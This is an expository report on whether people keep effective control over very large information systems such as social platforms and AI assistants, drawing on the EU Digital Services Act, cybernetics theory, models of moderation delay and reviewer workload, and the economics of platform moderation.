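# Whether Humans Retain Effective Control over Fast-Growing Information Systems and the Means of Overseeing Them

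## What control means here, and what tools of oversight exist

An information system is a service, such as a social network, search engine or AI assistant, that collects, ranks, produces or delivers information to many people. Most of what these systems do happens without a person watching. Software picks the posts in a feed, other software looks for posts that break the rules, and an AI assistant writes a separate answer for each user. Engineers, content reviewers, managers and public authorities supervise these systems in some way, but people disagree about how far that supervision amounts to control.

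Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp in September 2026. The company had 66,775 employees at the end of that month, 15% fewer than a year before. Suppose each user sees 100 items a day (an invented round number). That makes 364 billion choices a day about what to show to whom. If every Meta employee did nothing but check these choices for eight hours a day, at ten seconds each, checking one day's choices would take about 1,900 working days, or more than seven years. In what sense does anyone control such a service?

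AI assistants have reached a similar size much faster. OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. The figure was 100 million in November 2023, according to a table in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google says its Gemini app has a billion users a month, though the Polish broadcaster TVN24 warns in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that monthly and weekly counts are not comparable.

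Moderation is the work of finding and restricting content that breaks rules or laws. Online platforms in the European Union must file a record of each restriction they impose. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software had made 43% of the decisions with no human involvement. At 30 seconds per record, a person could read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 22,000 people. A few marketplaces account for much of the total. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA*, a site that regroups the data by platform, reports that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. The database holds only restrictions, so it omits posts that platforms checked and left alone.

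Staff therefore control a service of this size through settings, not item by item. These settings are the written rules, the numbers that determine what ranks highly, and the estimated likelihood of a violation at which software removes a post. Changing a setting affects every item the software handles afterwards, so a few people can have a great deal of control, provided they know what the setting does.

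### Control and oversight

Control is the ability to change what a system does, in time and in the intended direction. Oversight is observing and judging what a system does, with or without the power to change it. Policy documents often treat the two words as synonyms. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to distinguish them, starting from a management research definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They place control before or during a system's operation, and count whatever happens afterwards or at the level of policy as oversight. That is a bit stricter than ordinary usage, in which a company that rewrites its ranking software after a scandal has plainly exercised control. Under their scheme, the inquiry into the scandal is oversight, and the rewritten software is a new control prompted by the inquiry.

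The people who have oversight of an advertisement may not be the ones who have control over it. A university researcher searching a platform's public archive of advertisements may find one for a fake investment scheme and see who paid for it and how many people it reached, but she cannot take it down. An engineer at the company could shut off the advertiser's account in seconds, but he never looks at advertisements and nobody has told him about this one, so it keeps running.

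Control is effective only if the supervisor sees the problem, can act on it, acts in time, and learns whether the action worked.

Manheim and Homewood treat seeing, the ability to detect failures, as the one thing every form of oversight needs. A log of past decisions is useful only if the person reading it can recognise a bad one. Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A second reviewer may catch what a tired colleague overlooked, but extra reviewers won't help if nobody understands the system well enough to recognise a certain kind of failure.

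The ability to act depends partly on technology and partly on authority. A developer that lets anyone download an AI model cannot change the copies other people run, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Some organisations employ a person to approve a machine's decisions but design the process so that the person cannot realistically refuse. Manheim and Homewood describe this as a veneer of human oversight over what is still an automated process.

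Supervision is too slow when harm occurs before the supervisor can understand the problem and react. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for human supervision, but this is not a concern because engineers can specify in advance everything the pump may do. A platform cannot specify in advance every post that shouldn't spread, so it has to make some judgments as posts appear, and these take time. How much time it has depends on whether anyone can reverse the harm. A bank can sometimes recover the money when it discovers a fraudulent transfer a day late, but removing a humiliating video after a day does not undo the harm from people having already seen it.

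Control also requires learning whether an action worked, which is difficult because a system's own data can hide its mistakes. Manheim and Homewood cite the example of predictive policing, where software sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes. Officers record more crime where they patrol, and the new records then seem to confirm the prediction. Feeds can lead to a similar error because a platform infers what users like from their reactions to posts that its own software chose.

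Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage by detection by remediation as a rough measure of supervision. Suppose a company's checks reach 90% of its content, find 80% of the violations there, and lead to a fix for 70% of those. If violations are equally common everywhere, the company has fixed about half of them (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The 80% is the hard number to obtain because it depends on how many violations the checks missed. Estimating it requires examining a random sample of content by other means.

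All of this applies to whoever is doing the supervising, which leaves three questions that are easy to run together:

- Can the company control its own system? Meta's managers may want less fraud in the feed and not know which change would bring that about.
- Can the public control the company? Here the supervisors are regulators, courts, legislators and users, and what they want may differ from what the managers want.
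- Can anyone control the oversight machinery itself? Detection software, human reviewers and auditors all make mistakes, so somebody has to check them as well.

The answers can differ for the same service. A company with complete control over its ranking software might use it in ways most of the public would reject. A regulator might win a case against a company whose engineers do not know how to repair the fault. Both might rely on a detection program that misses most violations in a language such as Maltese.

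### How a post passes through a platform

Suppose someone in Lyon uploads a short video. The details and order of the steps vary by company, but a common design works roughly as follows.

Software first compares the video with a library of files already known to be illegal. It then runs classifiers, which are programs trained on past examples, and each one estimates the probability that the video breaks a particular rule. The company chooses what happens at each level of probability. For example, using invented figures, it might remove anything above 0.95 automatically, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up. If the company lowers the upper threshold to 0.9, the software removes more forbidden videos and more harmless ones. A harmless item that the system treats as a violation is called a false positive.

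A video that stays up competes for a place in people's feeds. When a user opens the app, the recommender system, which is the software that chooses and orders what each person sees, gathers a set of candidate posts and predicts how this user will react to each. It multiplies every predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for likes × probability of a like) + (weight for replies × probability of a reply) + …

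Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. With a weight of 1 for likes and 10 for replies, a video with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If an engineer doubles the weight for replies, the same video scores 0.5. Videos that start arguments then move up in everybody's feed, although nobody has made a decision about any particular video.

Users can also report the video. Reports from "trusted flaggers", independent expert groups that a national authority has approved, get priority. A human reviewer then compares the video with the company's rules and the law, though AI models have begun to take over some of this work. The reviewer may leave the video alone, remove it, label it, rank it lower, cut off the uploader's payments or suspend the account.

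In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online services, governs what happens next. Under the text the Council of the EU published when the law was adopted in 2022, a platform that restricts the video must send the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether software found the video or made the decision, and how to contest the outcome. The uploader then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. A person who reported the video has the same right if the platform decided to leave it up. Software may make the original decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint.

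Either of them can also take the dispute to an independent body outside the company, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. The body can find that the platform was wrong but cannot force it to put the video back. They can still go to court at any stage.

### The tools of oversight

The path above is almost entirely inside the company. People outside the company have the following tools, most of which got their current European form from the DSA.

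- Transparency reports give yearly totals for a service's moderation: orders from authorities, notices from users, restrictions, complaints, reversed decisions, and indicators of how often automated tools err. The largest services report every six months, and the first reports on a common template appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.
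- Statements of reasons go to the Commission's public database as well as to the user, with personal data taken out. Officials expect to compare these records with the totals in the transparency reports, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains, which would be a check on the reporting itself.
- Risk assessments are yearly reports in which a very large service identifies the harms that its design and use may cause. They must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and the effects on health, minors and gender-based violence. A service must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on these risks.
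- Independent audits take place every year at the company's expense. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and after anything short of "positive" the company has a month to adopt a plan for the recommendations or justify rejecting them.
- Researchers can study data that is already public on the service, and "vetted" researchers at research organisations can obtain internal data through a national authority. A company can ask the authority to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.
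- Appeals bodies are the independent organisations that hear disputes between users and platforms. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.
- Regulators can demand documents, carry out inspections and require a company to explain its algorithms. The Commission also runs an anonymous channel for whistleblowers inside the largest services.
- Courts hear claims against platforms and also companies' challenges to regulators. They matter outside Europe too: in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to about $18.6 billion to settle litigation by 52 US attorneys general over teenagers' mental health.
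- Outside evaluators of AI models test a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, often before release. Manheim and Homewood class this kind of testing as oversight, since the developer still has to fix whatever the testers find.

### Duties and penalties under the Digital Services Act

The DSA places more duties on some types of service than on others. Every intermediary service, from internet access to social networks, must publish its moderation rules and apply them with regard for users' rights. Hosting services, which store what users upload, must also give reasons for their restrictions and let anyone report illegal content. Online platforms must also run a complaints system, cooperate with the appeals bodies and avoid manipulative interface design. They must explain the main factors in their recommender systems and why some count more than others. Micro and small companies are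 exempt from many of these rules.

The strictest obligations apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of its population. These services must assess their risks, undergo audits and give researchers access to internal data. They must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user, keep a searchable archive of advertisements, and appoint a head of compliance who reports directly to the company's leadership. The Commission supervises how they meet these obligations, while national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller services.

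The DSA gives companies much choice in how to comply. A very large service must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, but the law sets no limit on, for example, how many illegal posts may remain online or for how long. Even in a crisis, when the Commission can order a service to act against a serious threat to public security or health, the company chooses the specific measures.

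The Commission has only just extended the heaviest layer of duties to AI assistants. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, bringing the total number of designated services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, as PPC Land (2026) reported, more than three times the threshold. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they start around the turn of the year for these three services.

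If the Commission suspects a breach by a very large service, it can request information, open an investigation and issue preliminary findings. The company then has at least 14 days to respond. It can in effect settle by offering binding commitments. Otherwise the Commission may find a breach, order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is 1% for misleading answers or a refused inspection. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these fines.

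Companies that go on disobeying also face daily penalties, but summaries of the law disagree about the maximum. The law professor Steve Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, gives it as 5% of worldwide annual turnover per day, which would reach a full year's turnover in 20 days. The Commission's power is clumsily worded, but the parallel provision for national authorities, *Article 52*, sets a cap of 5% of average *daily* turnover, and that is the more sensible reading of both. On that reading, a company with a turnover of $200 billion a year would face at most $12 billion for a breach, $2 billion for misleading the Commission, and about $27 million for each day of continued disobedience.

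Blocking a service is the last resort. The Commission must have exhausted its other powers, and the breach must be continuing and causing serious harm that no other power could prevent. Even then, the Commission can only ask the national authority where the company is established to seek a court order.

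## Theory: when volume and speed exceed a supervisor's capacity

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that machines can act too fast for the people in charge to control them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular view that a machine can do only what its makers have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

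Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they may do so only after it has finished its task. Working brakes won't help a driver who needs two seconds to notice a wall and brake if the car will hit it in one. The machines Wiener had in mind included checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by reviewing records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

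A supervisor may also have the power to act but lack the information to use it well. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but his nerves no longer signal where his legs are, so he cannot stand up. A platform that can delete any post in a second but does not know which posts break its rules has the same problem. In another of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

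Wiener concluded that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This leaves several possible ways to keep control. People can slow the machine down, make its actions reversible, get information sooner, or choose the purpose more carefully. Wiener also noted that two controllers running at very different speeds work together badly, whichever is faster, which suggests looking at the ratio of their speeds.

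### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Wiener's argument is about time, but the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already worked out a limit that applies even to a supervisor with unlimited time. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asked how many different responses a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature.

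Ashby described the problem as a game. Player D (for disturbance) picks a row in the table below. Player R (for regulator) sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and R wants it to be *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without column γ, R can still get *a* against 1 and 2, but however skilled R is, the outcome against 3 will be *c* or *b*.

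The general rule is that if a table has r rows and c columns, and no column contains the same outcome twice, R cannot hold the number of different outcomes below r/c. The proof is short. Since each column contains a given outcome at most once, R must switch to a new column every time to get that outcome again, and after c rows there are no new columns left. One outcome can therefore cover at most c rows. With nine disturbances and three responses, R has to put up with at least three outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, "variety" being the number of distinct states something can take. If V is the logarithm of that number, the law becomes

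V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

R also has to find out which row D has picked, so the capacity of the channel that brings it information limits how well it can regulate. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general facing ten divisions, whose manoeuvres take a million bits a day per division to describe (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million he would need to counter every move.

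The law is a theorem about tables in which no column repeats an outcome, which means that every disturbance calls for its own response. Replacing the ten divisions with a billion posts therefore does not settle the question, because the posts may not meet this condition. Ashby also showed that if each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With 1,000 kinds of disturbance (r) and ten responses (c), at least 100 outcomes will occur under the strict condition. If the surroundings make every 100 disturbances lead to the same outcome under any given response, the minimum is one. An online summary, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, calls this help from the surroundings "buffering".

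Ashby's own illustration was a tortoise and a fencer. The fencer wears no armour, so he must watch his opponent closely and parry each thrust in a different way. The tortoise's shell stops many kinds of bites and blows without the tortoise needing to know anything about them. Human reviewers defend a platform as the fencer does. A limit on how many people can receive a forwarded message works more like the shell. It slows hoaxes, scams and threats without anyone having to identify them, but it also slows jokes and flood warnings.

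### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that even a good design would usually arrive in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that societies can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

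Closer study can only partly make up for the lack of early knowledge about a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once people deploy it widely and build it into their work and institutions. In a recent case, the AI assistant ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users before the EU's strictest duties applied to it.

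Genus and Stirling point out that most of Collingridge's work was about ways around the dilemma, though later writers often cite the dilemma as if it were his final conclusion. He wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies with a low "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, where people can find and fix a mistake quickly and the mistake costs little in the meantime. The worst technologies on these measures have long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and depend on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

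A social network is an odd fit for this list. An engineer can change a ranking weight in an afternoon and change it back the next day, which nobody can do with a reactor. The company can also try the change on 1% of its users first and learn something about its effects before many people depend on it. But the things people have built around the software become entrenched, such as shops that get their customers from the feed. A change may take almost no technical work and still be expensive for those shops. Engineers also keep adding features, and each new one has its own early period when it is easy to change.

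Genus and Stirling list some objections to Collingridge. Some critics say he separated technology too neatly from society. He also called for the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence a decision against powerful opponents, which is a large gap in a theory of public control.

### How earlier crises of control ended

Societies have lost control of fast-growing systems before and regained it. In *The Control Revolution*, Beniger (1986) traced the information society to what he called a crisis of control in the nineteenth century, when steam power moved goods faster than anyone could track them. Monoskop's *James R. Beniger* mentions fatal train wrecks and freight cars that companies misplaced for months.

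People responded by developing many new technologies for handling information. The telegraph sent messages across great distances almost at once. Rough Type's *Chaos and control* recounts that time zones, introduced in 1883, allowed companies to measure the flow of goods more precisely. By 1890 Herman Hollerith was using punch cards to tabulate the US census. Bureaucracy mattered even more than these inventions, because it organised people into a system for processing information.

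Beniger thought bureaucracies cope with scale partly by throwing information away. He defined rationalization as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". A railway clerk who records a crate's weight, destination and date can handle hundreds of crates a day because he ignores everything else about them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in his review of the book that Beniger counted product standardization as an information technology. That makes sense in Ashby's terms, since the telegraph let managers respond to more kinds of disturbance and standard products reduced the number of kinds they faced.

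Beniger's history is evidence against the idea that growth must always outrun control, but it leaves several reasons for worry. Recovery was slow, since the trouble began with the early railways and the response was not at its fastest until around 1900. His examples are also mainly American, and success in one country does not guarantee success in another. Information also goes missing. A platform that reduces a reader's reaction to the probabilities of a like and a reply is simplifying as the clerk did, and its records will not show whether the post did the reader any good.

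Beniger also wrote that the new control was more centralised than the old. Large companies and government offices replaced local, face-to-face dealings, and companies used mass advertising to manage what people bought. His history is therefore strong evidence that companies can learn to run enormous systems, but much weaker evidence that the public can control those companies.

### How delay reduces the benefit of removal

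Wiener's point about the ratio of speeds becomes exact in a simple model of removals. Suppose attention to a post fades exponentially with time constant λ, which is the time it takes for attention to fall to about 37% of its starting level. After t hours, the share of the post's total exposure still to come is e^(−t/λ). Suppose too that the platform removes the post after a random delay with mean τ, and that these delays follow an exponential distribution. Averaging the remaining share over all possible delays gives the share of exposure that removal prevents:

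∫₀^∞ (1/τ) e^(−t/τ) × e^(−t/λ) dt = λ/(λ + τ).

Only the ratio of τ to λ matters, so a platform gets the same benefit from halving its delay as from making posts spread half as fast.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found that Facebook posts in the US news ecosystem get 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. If the decay is exponential, a realistic λ is 30/ln 10, or about 13 hours. The other rows of the table use typical half-lives (the time in which a post collects half of its reactions) that Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, took from an earlier survey of platforms. Dividing a half-life by ln 2 gives λ.

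| Posts | λ | Mean delay of 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 week | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook news posts (90% in 30 hours) | 13 hours | 93% | 35% | 7% | 4% |
| Twitter (half-life 24 minutes) | 35 minutes | 37% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Facebook (half-life 105 minutes) | 2.5 hours | 72% | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| Instagram (half-life 20 hours) | 29 hours | 97% | 55% | 15% | 8% |
| YouTube (half-life 8.8 days) | 12.7 days | almost 100% | 93% | 64% | 48% |

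A deadline of one day would be fairly strict for YouTube and nearly worthless for Twitter, at least in this model.

These figures are illustrative and depend on some doubtful assumptions. The model treats delay as unrelated to a post's popularity, but users probably report widely seen posts sooner, which would make removal more effective than the table suggests. It also assumes that the platform eventually removes every violating post and that no copies survive, which makes removal look more effective than it is. The results also depend heavily on the delays being exponentially distributed. With a mean of 24 hours, some posts come down within minutes, and these account for much of the benefit. If every news post came down after exactly 24 hours, removal would prevent only 16% of exposure instead of 35%. A platform's average delay is therefore a poor guide to its performance without knowing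 how widely delays vary.

The two Facebook rows differ by a factor of five. They come from different sets of posts, but a gap like this is also expected if attention drops steeply at first and then lingers, a pattern that an exponential curve cannot reproduce.

Schneider and Rizoiu use a curve with a long tail, and they count the further posts that each post provokes. They fitted their model to two sets of tweets from the second half of 2022, about 479,000 with the hashtag #climatescam and 279,000 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. The model has three main quantities. The *potential harm*, n\*, is the number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly sets off. The half-life is the time in which half of these appear. The reaction time, Δ, is the fixed delay before the platform removes the post. If n\* is below 1, each post starts a family that eventually dies out and has on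 average 1/(1 − n\*) members, including the original. Removal after Δ cuts n\* to a lower figure, n\*(Δ), and so shrinks the whole family. The harm reduction is

(n\* − n\*(Δ)) / (1 − n\*(Δ)).

For #climatescam the median n\* was 0.75 and the median half-life about 7.5 minutes. On Schneider and Rizoiu's curve, about 14% of a post's direct offspring are still to come after a day, whereas exponential decay would leave none. Removal at 24 hours lowers n\* from 0.75 to about 0.65 and cuts the average family by 29%, from 4 posts to 2.8. For the nationalist hashtags, with a median n\* of 0.44, the reduction was 13%. Late removal is therefore still useful in this model, especially for the posts that spread most.

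This encouraging result depends on the platform also finding every harmful descendant within 24 hours after it is posted. Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that harmful and harmless tweets on a topic spread in the same way, because they selected tweets by hashtag without judging whether each one was harmful. They treated 24 hours as the EU's deadline, although the DSA sets no fixed number of hours.

### How volume overwhelms reviewers

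Schneider and Rizoiu thought the platforms had enough moderators. They cited estimates of 15,000 moderators at Facebook, 10,000 at YouTube and 1,500 at Twitter, each handling 600 to 800 items a day. For Facebook, that is roughly 10 million decisions a day. Whether that is enough depends on how many harmless posts end up in the queue.

A hypothetical platform receives a billion posts a day, of which 0.1%, or one million, break the rules. Its detector correctly classifies 99% of violating posts and 99% of harmless ones. It catches 990,000 violations, but it also flags 9.99 million of the 999 million harmless posts. The queue therefore holds about 11 million posts, and only 9% of them are violations. Although the detector is very accurate, most of its flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber violations 999 to 1.

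A reviewer who spends one minute on each post and works six hours a day can check 360 posts. At that pace, checking the queue takes about 30,500 reviewers, and reading all billion posts would take 2.8 million. At the faster pace that Schneider and Rizoiu cite, around 700 items a day, checking the queue takes about 15,700 reviewers, which is close to the estimate for Facebook's actual reviewer workforce. A large company can therefore have people check what its software flags, if it accepts about half a minute per decision, but it cannot have them check everything.

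Human review does not solve the problem of rare violations, because reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of the posts in the queue, they will remove 940,500 violating posts and 499,500 harmless ones, so about a third of all removals will be wrong. Deleting everything the detector flags without review would be far worse, because it would remove almost 10 million harmless posts every day.

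If the number of posts grows tenfold, a company needs ten times as many reviewers, unless its detector improves or it accepts more errors.

### Control without reading every item

People cannot review every post at this scale. This would make control impossible only if control required a separate human decision about each post, the same strict condition that Ashby put on his table and then relaxed. People can also control a platform through its design, using settings that apply to every post, and check a small number of posts to see whether the design works.

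Better detectors are the most obvious improvement, and the gains are large. The figures below keep the billion posts and the one million violations.

| Detector accuracy on both kinds of post | Posts flagged per day | Share that violate | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11 million | 9% | 30,500 |
| 99.9% | 2 million | 50% | 5,550 |
| 99.99% | 1.1 million | 91% | 3,055 |

A company could also run a second, slower program, such as a large language model, on everything the first one flags. If the second program was also right 99% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the queue would shrink to about 1.1 million posts. But the two programs will often fail on the same posts, such as jokes that quote threats, so the queue would shrink by less.

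People still have to check the detector, and random sampling makes this feasible. In a random sample of 100,000 posts, about 100 will be violations, give or take 20. This puts the share of posts that break the rules between 0.08% and 0.12%, and 278 reviewers can check the sample in a day. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the platform, so 278 reviewers would also be enough for a platform a hundred times larger. Estimating the share separately for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 24 samples of this size and about 6,700 reviewer-days of work.

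Sampling is much worse at revealing what the detector misses. In the example, the 989 million unflagged posts include 10,000 violations, so a random sample of 100,000 will contain about one, too few to tell a good detector from a mediocre one. Reviewers can concentrate on posts that the detector nearly flagged, but they will then tend to overlook violations that it rated clearly harmless.

Limits on how fast content spreads work even when nobody knows which posts are harmful. In the exposure model, making news posts spread half as fast raises the share of exposure prevented with a 24-hour delay from 35% to 52%. A platform could also stop promoting any post that reaches 10,000 views until a person has reviewed it. If one post in 10,000 reached that threshold (an invented figure), reviewers would have 100,000 posts to read each day, which would take the same number of people as reviewing the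 sample. This protects large audiences but doesn't help a teenager whose classmates are sharing a humiliating video, because 300 views are enough to do the damage.

Small reductions in sharing can have large effects because they compound. In a family of posts with n\* = 0.9, each harmful post leads on average to a total of ten, including itself. Cutting n\* by a tenth, to 0.81, lowers the total to 5.3, a fall of 47%. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, found a similar effect using a more detailed model fitted to 10.5 million posts about misleading stories from the 2020 US election. In their simulations, removing all posts on a story after 30 minutes cut the total by 94%, and removing them after four hours cut it by 56%. Making the story 10% less viral after four hours cut it by 45%.

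These estimates assume that the platform acts on every such story, and the benefit falls sharply if it catches only a fifth of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore also simulated several modest measures together. They slowed 5% of the stories after two hours, removed a fifth of those after four hours, reduced everyone's sharing by 10% with prompts, and banned some repeat offenders. The total fell by 53%, even though staff would have had to examine only a small share of the stories.

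An AI assistant leaves no comparable time to intervene. The user reads an answer seconds after the software produces it, and often nobody else sees it, so deleting it the next day prevents almost nothing. This is close to Wiener's machine that people cannot interrupt in time. The developer has to act beforehand, by training the model differently or filtering each answer before it reaches the user, and can then sample conversations to see how well this works. A fix to the model has the advantage of applying to everyone's conversations at once.

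A company can lower a post's rank in a feed, which is gentler than deleting it. It can subtract a penalty from the post's score in proportion to the estimated probability that the post breaks a rule. Suppose a video scores 0.3 and a detector estimates a 40% probability of a violation. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 and the score falls to 0.1. Fewer people see the video, but it stays up, so if the detector was wrong the uploader loses only some of her audience. The company can also reduce the weight given to replies, which lowers the scores of posts that start arguments and doesn't require a detector.

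All these methods need somebody to adjust them as conditions change. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could make these adjustments as a thermostat does, by repeatedly comparing the state of the whole platform with a target. They simulated 10,000 users over 100 time steps. For each post, a moderation program could do nothing, warn the user, show the post to fewer people, remove it or ban the user. The targets were low average harmfulness and the levels of activity and engagement the platform would have had without moderation. Tessa and colleagues scored each program by its squared distance from these targets, so lower scores are better.

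Tessa and colleagues' best program took account of the current gap from the targets, how long the gap had lasted and whether it was growing. It scored 0.061, where lower is better. A program that matched the severity of its response to each post, without looking at the platform as a whole, scored 0.315. Deleting every post above a fixed level of harmfulness scored 0.645, which was worse than the 0.462 for not moderating at all. The best program intervened more often than the one that deleted posts, but it mostly used milder measures. When the researchers added a temporary surge of harmful posts, it scored 0.649, against 1.241 for the best program with simpler rules.

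The simulation is easier for the programs than a real platform would be, because they take the harmfulness of each post as given and the effects of a warning or a removal never wear off. The scores also depend on what Tessa and colleagues chose to count. Every program that deleted posts by a simple rule met the harmfulness target, and scored lower only because users then posted less and received less engagement. Any of these programs would have satisfied a regulator who cared only about harmful content, but a company that sells advertising would have had good reason to prefer the program that kept people posting.

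## Economic models of why platforms invest in reach before control

A company that sells advertising loses money when people post and read less, so it has a reason to use even effective controls sparingly. It may spend too little on control even if everyone who works there wants less harm.

Part of the explanation is network effects, which means that each user makes a service more useful to the others. A platform that grows quickly becomes hard for rivals to catch, while one that loses users becomes less attractive to those who remain. Growth also pays directly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, write advertising revenue as a product of four quantities:

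price of a minute of attention to ads × minutes of ads per minute of content × minutes of content per user × number of users.

If nothing else changes, keeping people on the platform 5% longer adds 5% to revenue. Advertising accounts for over 97% of Meta's revenue.

Much of the harm falls on people who are not the company's customers. If a false rumour on a platform leads a mob to wreck a shop, the shopkeeper's losses do not appear in the company's accounts. Economists call a cost like this a negative externality.

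### What a company gains and loses from control

A company that maximises profit adds control until the next bit would cost as much as it brings in:

extra staff and computing + lost revenue = revenue kept from users and advertisers + reduction in expected penalties.

The expected penalty is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Suppose a company is considering a stricter filter for scam posts (all the figures are invented). The filter would cost $100 million a year in staff and computing, and $300 million in lost advertising. It would stop users and advertisers worth $150 million a year from leaving. It would also lower the yearly chance of a $5 billion fine from 4% to 2%, an expected saving of $100 million. The company would lose $150 million a year overall, so it rejects the filter. The filter might save scam victims $1 billion a year, but this does not affect the decision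 unless the victims leave, sue or persuade a regulator to act.

Better detection software would make the filter cheaper to run and reduce the revenue lost through wrongly removed posts. Filtering loses more revenue if the harmful posts hold people's attention or the scammers buy advertisements. The revenue it preserves depends on how easily users can go elsewhere and how much advertisers mind appearing next to scams.

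A fine gives the company a reason to buy the filter only if the filter makes the fine less likely. To change the decision in this example, a regulator would have to either raise the fine to $12.5 billion, slightly more than the DSA maximum for a company with a turnover of $200 billion, or catch breaches so reliably that the filter lowered the chance of a fine by five percentage points instead of two. Delay also weakens the incentive, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine five years away counts for about 62% of its amount.

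Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) analyse a similar choice in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*. In their online appendix, they argue that reviewing millions of posts probably costs a company much more than leaving harmful ones up. They note that Germany's fines on Facebook for failing to remove hateful posts were infrequent and no higher than €2 million. Internal Meta documents contain the company's figures for expected fines and for how much revenue safety measures may cost.

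### Advertising and subscriptions

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compared a platform that sells advertising with one that charges its users. Each person in their model has a position x between 0 (mildest) and 1 (most extreme) and posts content of that kind. Posting gives a benefit of αx, so extreme users enjoy it most. Reading gives a benefit of v, minus a loss for every post more extreme than the reader's own. The company removes everything above a threshold y, and the people who post such things leave. If everyone between x and y is on the platform, the benefit to a person at x is

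αx + v − (y² − x²)/2.

A company that sells advertising wants as many users as possible. With v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, only 47% of people join an unmoderated platform, because the mildest 53% find it too unpleasant. If the company removes everything above 0.71, it loses the most extreme 29% of people, but everyone else joins. Moderation is therefore profitable here without any fines or public pressure.

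A subscription company also cares how much each person will pay. It removes more, because people will pay more for a milder feed.

| Platform (v = 0.25, α = 0.2) | Removes posts above | Share of people who join |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, without moderation | – | 47% |
| Advertising, most profitable choice | 0.71 | 71% |
| Subscription, most profitable choice | 0.41 | 41% |
| Greatest total benefit to users | 0.61 | 61% |

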